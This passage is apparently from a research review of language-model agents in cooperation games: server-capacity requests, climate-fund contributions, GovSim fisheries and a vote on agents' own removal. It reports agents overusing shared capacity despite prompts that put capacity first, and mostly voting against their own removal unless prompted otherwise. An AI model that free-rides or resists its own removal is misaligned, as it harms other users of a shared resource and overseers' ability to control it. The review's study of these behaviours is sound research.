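| **All five ask for 4** | 4 | – |
| **One asks for 8** | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| **Four ask for 8** | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| **All five ask for 8** | – | 2 |

An agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do. But if all five ask for 8, each gets half of what it would get if all five asked for 4.

Huang and colleagues compared three prompts. The first put the agent's own task first, the second put staying within the server's capacity first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third reduced overuse, but no prompt eliminated it, even though the agents saw a report on the cuts after every round.

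Overuse under the first prompt is weak evidence of selfishness, because the agents were following instructions. Overuse when the prompt put capacity first is more worrying, because the agents either failed to work out a safe request or relied on others to ask for less. Three runs of five rounds per prompt are too few to estimate how common the problem would be. A hard limit of 4 units per agent would prevent it, but would waste capacity whenever one service needed less.

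### How much depends on the prompt

The standard prompt that Huynh and colleagues used never told the models what to aim for. It called the fund a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target, so a model that paid at zero risk may simply have taken this as its task. Neutral wording made little difference on average, but adding that only the player's own final payoff mattered had a large effect at zero risk:

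| | Neutral wording | Neutral wording with selfish goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 |

For Claude, Gemini and Qwen, much of the apparent generosity therefore depended on the prompt not specifying a goal. Most models still didn't weigh the size of the risk when given the selfish goal, and only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed much less at a risk of 10 percent (7.7 units) than at 90 percent (20.1 units).

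Small changes to the prompt can also replace one failure with another. The standard prompt included two hints at an equal split. Removing them raised Qwen's average payment from 18.4 to 34.7 units, so its groups went from missing the target to paying far too much.

Rehm found an even larger effect when agents voted on a law that would remove them from a fishery unable to feed everyone. They approved their own removal 34 percent of the time with no extra sentence, 91 percent with a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5 percent with one about self-interest. Even near-synonyms can lead to different strategies. In Willis and colleagues' common-pool game, strategies written under the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

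Results also depend on the model version. In GovSim, GPT-4 kept the resource going in one of 15 runs and GPT-4o in eight. Most models in the 2026 studies are smaller or cheaper, and Huynh and colleagues deliberately chose the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. The strongest models from the same developers may cooperate more or less than these. Rehm's agents did better with longer reasoning, but he cites other studies in which models that reason more cooperate less.

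A model may also recognise a famous game and repeat what people have written about it. The neutral prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* removed the game's name, and four of the five models still contributed similar amounts on average at low and high risk, so the name alone probably doesn't trigger their behaviour. But six players, 40 units and a target of 120 have appeared in published work since 2008, so a model might recognise the game from its numbers. Recognition doesn't guarantee good play either. Models did worse in GovSim's pasture than in its fishery, even though the pasture follows the best-known story about overuse, Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons". None of these studies tests recognition directly. Researchers could test it by changing the endowments and target so that the familiar equal split is clearly a bad choice, then checking whether models still choose it.

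### Cooperation without movement

None of these five simulations has a spatial world. The lake is a number, and an agent contributes by writing another number, so its contribution always takes effect immediately. In OpenSocialJax, by contrast, language-model agents had to fetch tools before they could clean. Poor navigation there can stop an agent that is trying to help, and it may also limit the damage done by an agent trying to free ride.

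The results are therefore better evidence about whether a language-model rider would pedal a Megabike than about whether it could help steer one. They also give a reason to check whether the rider pedals less when the threat is far away or when the others are already pedalling hard enough. A rider that pedals equally hard in every round would look cooperative, but it might have no energy left when the group needs to escape.
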